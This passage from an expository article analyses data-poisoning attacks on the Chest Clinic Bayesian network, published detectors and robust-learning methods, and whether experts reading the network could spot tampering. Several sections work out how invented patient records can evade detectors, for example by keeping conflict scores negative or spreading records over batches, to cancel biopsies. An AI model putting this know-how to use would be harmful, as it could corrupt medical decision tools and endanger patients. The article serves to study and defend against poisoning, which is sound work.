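The detector would hold back the third patient, whose cancer the X-ray missed. It would also hold back the second, although one patient in twenty has exactly her combination of values. The combinations with positive scores have a total probability of about 15 per cent, so the clinic would have to check about 300 patients in a clean batch of 2,000.

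The score comes from *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict* (2013), which recommends it for spotting flawed findings and cases outside a network's scope but warns that the significance of particular positive values needs more work. *Conflict and Surprise* (2013) shows that the score is negative on average when the network is right. But in one of its examples, a correct network still produces a positive score 55 per cent of the time, so zero is a poor threshold for suspicion.

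Holding back genuine patients' records can distort the network. In the Chest Clinic, every patient with bronchitis, neither of the other diseases and no breathlessness gets a positive score, so their record is held back. Suppose the clinic starts with 12,000 verified records, receives four clean batches of 2,000, and never checks the records it held back. The table entry for breathlessness in patients with only bronchitis would then rise from 0.80 to 0.87, even with no attacker.

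### What gets past the detector

The tuberculosis patient in the last row has a very low score because all her findings fit together. The ten invented travellers with tuberculosis who nearly tripled the rate in one row of a table also have very low scores for this reason. They also don't change the graph, so neither layer would hold them back.

Invented patients designed to change the graph can also pass the second layer. One of the earlier attacks added about a dozen non-smokers with both bronchitis and lung cancer, which linked the two diseases in the graph. If the attacker also makes these patients breathless and gives them abnormal X-rays, each scores −5.1. If he then spreads them over several batches, the first layer won't react until the graph changes, and by then most of them are in the verified set.

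Alsuwat and colleagues nevertheless report success in their tests. The first layer caught the attacks that arrived in a single batch. It missed the ones spread over four batches, but the second layer found conflicting records in those. They say they ran more than 200 experiments on the slower attacks. But they wrote the false records by hand and didn't test an attacker who knew about the score and filled in the other columns to keep it negative.

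They also give no false-alarm rate for either layer. The first layer will sometimes flag clean data by chance. If two unrelated variables pass the first independence test with 12,000 records, a clean batch of 2,000 has roughly a 2 per cent chance of making them fail it. A graph has many such pairs, although a later test may still delete the resulting edge.

Real changes in the population can also be mistaken for poisoning. If a new virus made healthy people breathless, a breathless non-smoker with no other findings would score +1.5, and the clinic would hold back the records that showed the change. Alsuwat and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish poisoning from a real shift or from an error in the original network. Hatim Alsuwat (2019), one of the group, studied how to detect such shifts, known as concept drift, in his doctoral dissertation.

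### An error in the distance between graphs

The first layer compares the two graphs by scoring the difference for each pair of variables and adding up the scores. A new or missing edge adds 4, or 8 if the variable it points to has more than one parent. A reversed edge adds 2, or 8 if the variable it now points to has more than one parent. Any total above zero counts as a possible attack.

Alsuwat and colleagues wrongly state that even a reversal scored as 2 changes the Markov equivalence class. By Verma and Pearl's theorem, reversing an arrow without changing the v-structures keeps the network in the same class, as with the arrow between the visit to Asia and tuberculosis. Software that has to pick a direction for such an arrow might pick a different one after a new batch of data and set off a false alarm.

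The costs also don't distinguish harmless reversals from important ones. Turning a → b ← c into a ← b ← c changes the equivalence class because it destroys a v-structure, but it has the same cost of 2 as a harmless reversal. The clinic could avoid both problems by comparing the edges and v-structures of the two graphs directly.

### Watching one link over time

Alzahrani and colleagues proposed a different detector in 2024. They add a latent (unobserved) variable between two variables in the graph, to represent the strength of belief in the link. The calculation itself uses only counts. Suppose the clinic has n records so far, and k of them have a particular combination of values, such as a visit to Asia and tuberculosis. The program forms a beta distribution from these counts and tracks the height of its peak. For a rare combination, this is roughly

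$$\text{peak}\approx\frac{n}{\sqrt{2\pi k}}$$

The peak should rise as records accumulate, so the detector flags a batch if it falls.

They tested this on 15 simulated batches of 2,000 Chest Clinic records, looking at four links that an attacker might add or remove. The detector flagged two batches for each link, such as batches 3 and 8 for the link between a visit to Asia and tuberculosis. They claim a low false-positive rate but give no figure.

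By the formula above, the rate can't be very low for rare combinations. The true network would produce about one traveller with tuberculosis per batch. With numbers this small, the peak would fall at the third batch about 18 per cent of the time in clean data. When the detector flagged batch 3, the 6,000 records included six such patients, where three would be expected. Six or more would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

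The detector also seems to react to changes in the wrong direction. The test concerned attacks that remove the link between the visit and tuberculosis. An attacker removes this link by taking travellers with tuberculosis out of the data, which makes k smaller and the peak higher, so the detector would not react. It flagged the two batches because there were more of these patients than before.

The detector is too insensitive for common combinations. After five clean batches, about 315 of the 10,000 patients would have both bronchitis and lung cancer. A sixth batch increases n by a fifth, so the peak falls only if k increases by about 44 per cent, to more than 450. A clean batch would bring k to about 378. An attacker could therefore add about 70 invented patients to that batch without triggering the detector, and the 2018 attack needed only 13.

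### Learning from corrupted records when the graph is known

The clinic can use robust learning without identifying every false record. *Robust Learning of Fixed-Structure Bayesian Networks* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the graph is known and correct, every variable is yes/no, and no values are missing. The adversary sees all the records and the true probabilities, then replaces a fraction ε of the records with any others. The aim is to fill in the tables so that the learned network is close to the true one in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two networks give to the same event.

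Ordinary counting fails badly on poisoned data when there are many variables. Suppose a network consists of unrelated variables that are each "yes" half the time, and an adversary replaces 1 per cent of the records with rows of nothing but "yes". The estimated probability of "yes" rises from 0.5 to 0.505 for every variable. These errors add up, so the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions is about 0.04 with 100 variables and about 0.38 with 10,000.

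The same false records are easy to find if the program examines all the variables together. A genuine row of 10,000 values contains about 5,000 "yes" answers, give or take about 50, while a false one contains 10,000. The false rows make the variance of the number of "yes" answers about 100 times as large as it should be. In general, false records can shift many estimates at once only if they deviate in a similar direction, which increases the variance in that direction.

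Cheng and colleagues' algorithm uses this to filter the records.

1. Fill in the tables by counting.
2. Turn each record into a list with one number for every table row. If the patient belongs to that row, enter 1 or 0 for the variable's value. If not, enter the current estimate. In the Chest Clinic network, each patient's list has 18 numbers, of which eight come from her own record.
3. Calculate how each pair of entries varies together across the records. For clean data and correct tables, these covariances should be close to zero.
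4. Find the direction in which the covariances are largest. If they are small even there, stop and return the tables.
5. Otherwise, remove the records that lie furthest out in that direction, and start again.

They choose the cut-off in step 5 so that each round removes more false records than genuine ones. They prove that, apart from constant factors, the final error is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}}{\alpha\,c}$$

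Here α is the probability of the rarest combination of parent values, and every table entry lies between c and 1 − c. The number of variables doesn't appear in the bound. With ε = 0.01, the numerator is 0.021, so if α and c aren't small, the error is not much larger than the share of corrupted records. No method can get the error much below ε, even with a single variable.

### Why the guarantee doesn't cover the Chest Clinic

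The "either" table contains probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, so c is 0 and the bound is useless. The theorem also requires α to be larger than roughly ε/c. Some condition of this kind is unavoidable, because if 100 of 10,000 patients have visited Asia, an adversary who can replace 1 per cent of the records can replace all 100 of the travellers' records. No algorithm could then recover the travellers' true rate of tuberculosis.

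The method also needs a lot of data, at least on the order of m/ε² records, where m is the number of table entries. For the Chest Clinic's 18 entries and ε = 0.01, that is 180,000 records, ignoring constant factors.

A small error in total variation is a good guarantee for conclusions about the whole population, but it also allows a large error in a rare patient's diagnosis. The ten invented travellers badly distorted their row, but only about 1 per cent of patients belong to it, so the total variation between the clean and poisoned networks is less than 0.001. The filter wouldn't remove these records either. It looks for entries that deviate together, and if the clerk makes the rest of each record typical of a tuberculosis patient, only one entry in the list deviates.

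### How well the filter works in practice

In their 2018 version, Cheng and colleagues compared the filter with ordinary counting and with a method based on RANSAC, which fits models to random subsets of the data. They generated networks with 100 to 1,000 table entries, used 1,000 records per entry, and corrupted 10 per cent of the records. The filter's error was almost as low as that of counting only the uncorrupted records, which is the best anyone could hope for. They deliberately used some table entries close to 0 or 1, so the filter can work even when the theorem's conditions fail.

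They then tried ALARM, a network for monitoring patients, with 37 variables and 509 table entries. They converted it to 61 yes/no variables with 820 entries, drew a million records, and corrupted between 5 and 40 per cent of them. The filter again had the lowest error, which grew gradually as the corruption increased.

The false records in these tests came from another probability distribution, such as a different random network, and weren't designed to get past the filter. The theorem covers an adversary who designs records to do that, but only under conditions that ALARM doesn't meet.

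The 2018 algorithm is slow for large networks. With d variables, N records and a fraction ε of the data corrupted, its running time grows in proportion to Nd²/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Cheng and Lin (2021), in *Robust Learning of Fixed-Structure Bayesian Networks in Nearly-Linear Time*, reduced this to roughly Nd, the time it takes to read the data. For a network with 61 variables and 5 per cent corruption, this cuts the running time by a factor of about 1,200, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

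They turned the problem into robust mean estimation, which means estimating an average when some of the data are false. Their program starts with a guess for the tables. For each record, it lists the difference between the patient's value and the guess in the rows she belongs to, and 0 in all other rows. For each row, the true average of these lists is the guess's error multiplied by the row's frequency. The program approximates this average with a robust estimator, corrects the tables, and repeats. It runs fast because it can skip the zeros. In exchange, it requires a stricter condition on rare rows. With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.25, the rarest parent combination needs a probability of about 0.12 instead of 0.09, ignoring the constant factors in both conditions.

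### When the graph isn't known

Cheng and colleagues called learning without a known graph a "challenging open problem", and Cheng and Lin still assumed that the graph was given. Their guarantees therefore don't apply to a clinic that learns the graph by running the PC algorithm on possibly poisoned records, then filters the same records to estimate the probability tables.

The filter depends on the graph to recognise suspicious records. If the graph lacked the arrow from smoking to lung cancer, the entries for those two variables would vary together even in clean data. The filter could mistake this for corruption and remove genuine records of smokers with cancer. It would then add to the damage done by an attacker who had deleted that arrow. Experts who draw the graph by hand avoid this attack, but their graph has to be nearly right for the theorem to be useful.

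### Calculating how many records would overturn a result

A clinic can also measure its exposure to poisoned data without looking for an attack. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (Kim, 2026) measures how many added records it would take to change the conclusion of a study that estimates a treatment's effect from ordinary records. The method doesn't use a Bayesian network, but anyone who uses one should ask the same question.

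The audit covers an estimator that averages the following score over all the people in the study:

$$\varphi=\mu_1(X)-\mu_0(X)+\frac{A}{e(X)}\big(Y-\mu_1(X)\big)-\frac{1-A}{1-e(X)}\big(Y-\mu_0(X)\big)$$

X is a person's characteristics, A is 1 if she was treated and 0 if not, and Y is her outcome. One fitted model predicts her outcome with treatment (μ₁) and without it (μ₀), and another estimates e, her probability of treatment. If a treated person's probability of treatment was only 0.02, the formula multiplies her prediction error by 50, so a few such people can change the average a lot.

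The analyst lists false records that would pass the usual checks and sets limits on how many could come from each person, contributor and site. The program ranks the records by how far each would move the estimate and accepts them in that order, skipping any that would break a limit. Kim proves that this procedure finds the worst possible attack of every size, provided that the limits are nested (contributors within sites, for example) and the two fitted models stay fixed.

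Analysts refit their models when new records arrive. Kim therefore gives an approximation that includes the effect of refitting, uses it to choose which records to add, and then reruns the whole analysis with them. In one small example, the calculation with fixed models predicted that two added records would turn a positive effect negative, but after refitting it took four.

The main real example is a study of 1,566 people, which estimated that smokers gain 3.40 kg over ten years if they quit (standard error 0.44).

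| Records added | Largest fall after refitting | Largest rise after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (16 records) | 1.34 kg | 1.48 kg |
| 2% | 2.02 kg | 2.22 kg |

Sixteen records could therefore move the estimate by about three standard errors. Even at 5 per cent, the attack left the estimate just above zero, at 0.04 kg. This kind of attack can therefore greatly change the estimated size of the effect but is fairly unlikely to reverse its direction. Capping the multiplier in the formula at 5 hardly changed the original estimate and reduced the movement at 1 per cent to between 1.12 and 1.21 kg.

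In simulations, ordinary good practice wasn't enough to protect the estimate. With both fitted models correct and a true effect of 0.5, adding deliberately chosen records equal to 1 per cent of the data lowered the estimate by 0.11 when treated and untreated people were similar, and by 1.76 when they were very different. Adding randomly chosen records barely changed it. When up to 5 per cent could be added, stricter limits on each site and contributor reduced the largest shift in the estimate by 60 per cent with the models held fixed, but by only 9 per cent after refitting.

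Kim also derives a guaranteed upper limit on the movement after refitting. None of the 750 attacks tested exceeded it, but it was typically at least 10,000 times too large, so it would rarely reassure anyone. The more useful figures depend on the catalogue being realistic, and they cover only added records, not deleted or altered ones. A bad result also isn't evidence that anyone has tampered with the data.

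A similar audit of the Chest Clinic is easy if the graph is fixed and the tables come from simple counts in 10,000 records. Two invented travellers were enough to cancel the biopsy of a smoker who had been to Asia. An attacker who only raised the tuberculosis rate among non-travellers would need about 560 invented patients to cancel the biopsy of a smoker with an abnormal X-ray who hasn't travelled.

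The attacker has a better option, so an audit has to search a whole catalogue of options. About 260 invented smokers with tuberculosis and normal X-rays would be enough. Each of them raises the tuberculosis rate, lowers the cancer rate among smokers and makes the X-ray look less sensitive. The conflict score would hold back all 260, because tuberculosis and a normal X-ray rarely occur together, but it would let the two travellers through if their X-rays were abnormal.

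## Whether a readable network helps to expose tampering

A doctor who reads the network might notice the effects of false records that the conflict score misses, since she knows things about smoking, travel and lungs that aren't in the database. The usual argument that readability protects a model is that tampering leaves behind a false arrow or an odd number, which an expert can see is wrong.

The argument holds up well for honest mistakes. Luque and Díez, in *Decision analysis with influence diagrams using Elvira's explanation facilities*, report that colouring the arrows by sign exposed tables whose numbers contradicted what the experts had stated. They also describe a medical model that advised against a test, to their expert's surprise. When they made the program order the test anyway, they saw that even a positive result would leave the disease too improbable to treat, so the advice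 was right. (That model was an influence diagram, which adds decisions and their consequences to a Bayesian network.)

But an attacker, unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, may try to hide the change. An expert can catch it in the same way only if the expert knows which arrows to expect and the change shows in the graph and looks wrong.

### Removing the arrow from smoking to lung cancer

Suppose an attacker deletes the arrow from smoking to lung cancer and gives every patient the clinic's overall cancer rate of 5.5 per cent. The table shows the results for a smoker with an abnormal X-ray.

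| | Original network | Tampered network |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of cancer before the X-ray | 0.10 | 0.055 |
| Probability of cancer after the X-ray | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Fall if the doctor removes smoking from the evidence | 0.16 | 0 |
| Fall if she removes the X-ray | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Biopsy at a threshold of 0.5 | yes | no |

A correct explanation of the new result doesn't mention smoking, because the explanation accurately describes a false model in which smoking has no bearing on her cancer.

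Summary figures would hardly reveal the change. Seven of the eight variables keep their overall rates, and breathlessness rises only from 43.6 to 43.9 per cent. But in the graph, lung cancer now has no parents and its table is a single number, which a chest physician who looked at it would probably notice.

A doctor who reads only the explanations could easily miss the tampering. Kyrimi and colleagues' incremental method leaves smoking out of this patient's explanation even when it uses the original network, so its list of important findings would be the same before and after the attack.

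The tampering could show in the explanation of a breathless patient's diagnosis. In the original network, learning that a breathless patient with an abnormal X-ray smokes raises the probability of cancer from 0.62 to 0.72. In the tampered network, it lowers the probability from 0.61 to 0.58, because smoking makes bronchitis more likely and bronchitis accounts for the breathlessness. Most doctors would question an explanation that listed smoking as evidence against lung cancer.

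### Which arrows experts expect

The Chest Clinic network includes the link between smoking and lung cancer, which is unusually well known. In *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to judge which of the network's variables cause which. The participants read descriptions of the variables but didn't see the graph. They rated direct influences as −1, 0 or 1, and overall influences from −10 to 10.

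Some participants gave strong ratings to almost every pair of variables, while others' ratings varied a lot. Participants broadly agreed about some pairs but not others. Lin and colleagues plotted the strength of the answers, not their accuracy, so the study doesn't show how many people would have missed a deleted arrow. But it suggests that one reviewer's expectations are an unreliable standard for judging a graph.

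They also imagine a lung specialist who knows all about smoking but nothing about the effects of travel, and so has no opinion on the arrow from "visit to Asia" to "tuberculosis". In the earlier poisoning experiments, altering only three records was enough to remove that arrow.

Experts can also expect the wrong arrows. *DoWhy* (2021), a paper on software for causal analysis, reports that domain experts sometimes confuse correlation with causation, or don't understand the system well enough to draw its graph. It took 13 invented patients to add a false arrow between bronchitis and lung cancer, and a doctor who often sees both diseases in the same patients might accept it.

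People without specialist knowledge do even worse. In a user study in *CausalChat* (2024), such participants got 5 of 18 undirected edges wrong with only a statistical score to guide them. They got 7 of 18 wrong with the language model GPT-4 standing in for an expert, and 1 of 18 wrong with the paper's own tool. The comparison is rough because participants always worked through the three stages in this order and tended to take the easy edges first.

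### Extra arrows that look reasonable

An attacker who expects an inspection will avoid absurd changes. They could instead add an arrow from the start of a real causal chain to its end. Smoking causes bronchitis and bronchitis causes breathlessness, so an arrow directly from smoking to breathlessness looks sensible, although the true network doesn't have one.

*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) tested a simulated expert with this weakness. The expert approved or rejected proposed edges but couldn't tell a direct edge from a chain, and it let more incorrect edges into the graph than an expert who could. These edges agreed with the true causal order, so a human reviewer would also find it hard to object to them. Three of the five edges that Alsuwat and colleagues added to the Chest Clinic graph in 2018 connect the ends of a chain in this way.

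A believable extra arrow does little harm at first if the program fills in the new table from honest records. But it splits the table's rows, so each is based on fewer patients and a few false records can change it more. In 10,000 records with the network's exact proportions, about 360 patients have both bronchitis and "either" = yes, and 90 per cent of them are breathless. Adding smoking as a parent splits this row in two, and the row for non-smokers has only about 30 patients. Ten invented patients in that row who aren't breathless would lower its entry from 0.90 to 0.68. Without the extra arrow, the same ten would lower the combined row's entry only to 0.88.

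### Wrong numbers that don't look odd

Some changes to the data don't show in the graph at all. The two invented travellers with tuberculosis, who were enough to cancel a smoker's biopsy, raise the tuberculosis rate among visitors to Asia only from 5.0 to 6.9 per cent, and no arrow moves or changes colour.

A doctor could not tell that 6.9 per cent was wrong just by looking at it. With only 100 travellers in the records, the standard error of the original rate is about 2.2 percentage points, so chance could easily have produced the new figure.

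The explanation wouldn't look suspicious either. In both versions of the network, the smoker's trip to Asia is evidence against lung cancer, and only the size of the effect differs. A doctor could spot the difference by comparing the old and new explanations, but a doctor seeing the patient for the first time would have no earlier explanation to use.

### Whether seeing inside a model helps people find its mistakes

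There appears to be no published experiment in which experts looked for tampering in a Bayesian network. The user studies of explanations described earlier used unaltered networks. *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013) comes closest, but it tested whether statistical indices, not people, could find errors planted in a network about doctors' ability to treat patients. The errors were wrong nodes, arrows, states and prior probabilities. One was an extra node for where a doctor had done an internship, which supposedly affected how well the doctor treated certain patients.

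The best evidence about people comes from a much simpler kind of model than a Bayesian network. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four randomised experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. Some saw its coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw only its predictions.

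Participants who saw the coefficients of a model with two inputs were the best at guessing its predictions, but they were no better at noticing its mistakes. The researchers included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted participants from the strange flat. Seeing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference when a message pointed out the flat's unusual combination of rooms. It also made no significant difference in the experiment where participants wrote down their own estimates before they learned about the model.

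These results don't transfer directly to a doctor checking a network. The participants were laypeople, nobody had tampered with the model, and their task was to price flats rather than check coefficients. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that people will notice an error just because the relevant number is on the screen.

As a simple precaution, a clinic could ask its doctors to write down the arrows they expect before showing them the learned graph, much as Lin and colleagues did in their survey. This should help most with deleted arrows, since a reviewer sees only the arrows that are in the finished graph. According to *DoWhy*, people who can't name individual arrows may still be able to state constraints on the graph. For example, a doctor might specify that no disease can cause a past trip to Asia.

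### Explanations that mislead people or help attackers

Other researchers have studied explanations as a means of deception, mostly for classifiers such as neural networks. In *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) consider an attacker who alters a model's input while a person checks both the answer and its explanation. Their framework is conceptual, and they didn't test it on people.

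They argue that an attacker's options depend on the user's expertise. Someone with no expertise may accept any explanation. A full expert will recognise a wrong answer, so the attacker needs an ambiguous case in which a wrong answer has a reasonable explanation. With a partial expert, the explanation only has to make sense on the points she knows about. The lung specialist who knows nothing about travel is a partial expert, and the poisoned entry for travellers is in the part of the network she can't judge.

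If a doctor's diagnosis is wrong and the model's is right, an attacker can also change the input so that the model's diagnosis matches hers, which removes the only warning she would have had.

Vadillo and colleagues also review attacks on the explanations themselves. In one, researchers produced a trustworthy-looking explanation for a biased model by building a second model that closely imitated its answers but used harmless features instead of sensitive ones. In another, researchers retrained an image classifier so that the maps of "important" regions became useless while its accuracy stayed the same.

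A Bayesian network is better protected against this sort of trick if the program calculates explanations exactly from the network's own tables, because an attacker would then have to tamper with the explanation software or, as in the smoking example, with the network itself.

Attackers can also use explanations to work out what to change. In *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, Sánchez Collado (2026) studied models for electricity networks and industry, including systems that detect intruders, recognise disturbances in the power supply and process camera images. He found that explanations reduced attackers' uncertainty and helped them to poison training data, evade detection and copy models. He also tested a defence that spreads importance across more features, and found that it could make intrusion detection significantly more robust with little downside.

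Those experiments didn't test Bayesian networks like the Chest Clinic, but several of the methods for explaining such networks would also help an attacker. A counterfactual explanation shows which finding to falsify, such as the smoker's abnormal X-ray. Sensitivity analysis shows which table entry to poison, such as the X-ray's false-positive rate. An attacker with a copy of the network can work this out without the explanations, so hiding them would mainly hinder outsiders.

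### Checking the network against outside knowledge

The best argument for readability is that an auditor can check a named arrow or table entry against sources outside the model. For example, textbooks and clinical studies cover the link between smoking and lung cancer, and a national registry may have figures for tuberculosis in travellers. An auditor usually can't check a single weight in a neural network this way, because it has no counterpart in any textbook.

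An auditor can still test a neural network from the outside. She could enter the same patient once as a smoker and once as a non-smoker, and find that smoking made no difference. But she would have to think of that test. With the Chest Clinic network she can check everything, because it has only eight arrows and 18 numbers.

Readability also helps her to trace a problem to its source. With simple counting, the 6.9 per cent comes from 102 records, of which seven are cases of tuberculosis. If she compares those seven with the laboratory's files, she will find that two of the patients don't exist. In a neural network, each record can affect many weights, so it is much harder to trace a suspicious answer back to the records that caused it.

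Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the flat with three bathrooms after reading their model's coefficients and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They doubt that they could have done this as easily with a black box. The coefficients were very useful for finding this weakness, even though they didn't help people who were busy estimating prices.

A clinic would do better to have someone audit the network than to rely on doctors to notice problems while treating patients. In a large network, the auditor can use a measure such as link strength to decide where to start, since it can help her find the rows with few records. She also needs something reliable to compare the network with. For a graph of yeast genes, that might be a laboratory experiment, because a biologist could easily understand what a false arrow means without knowing that it is false.
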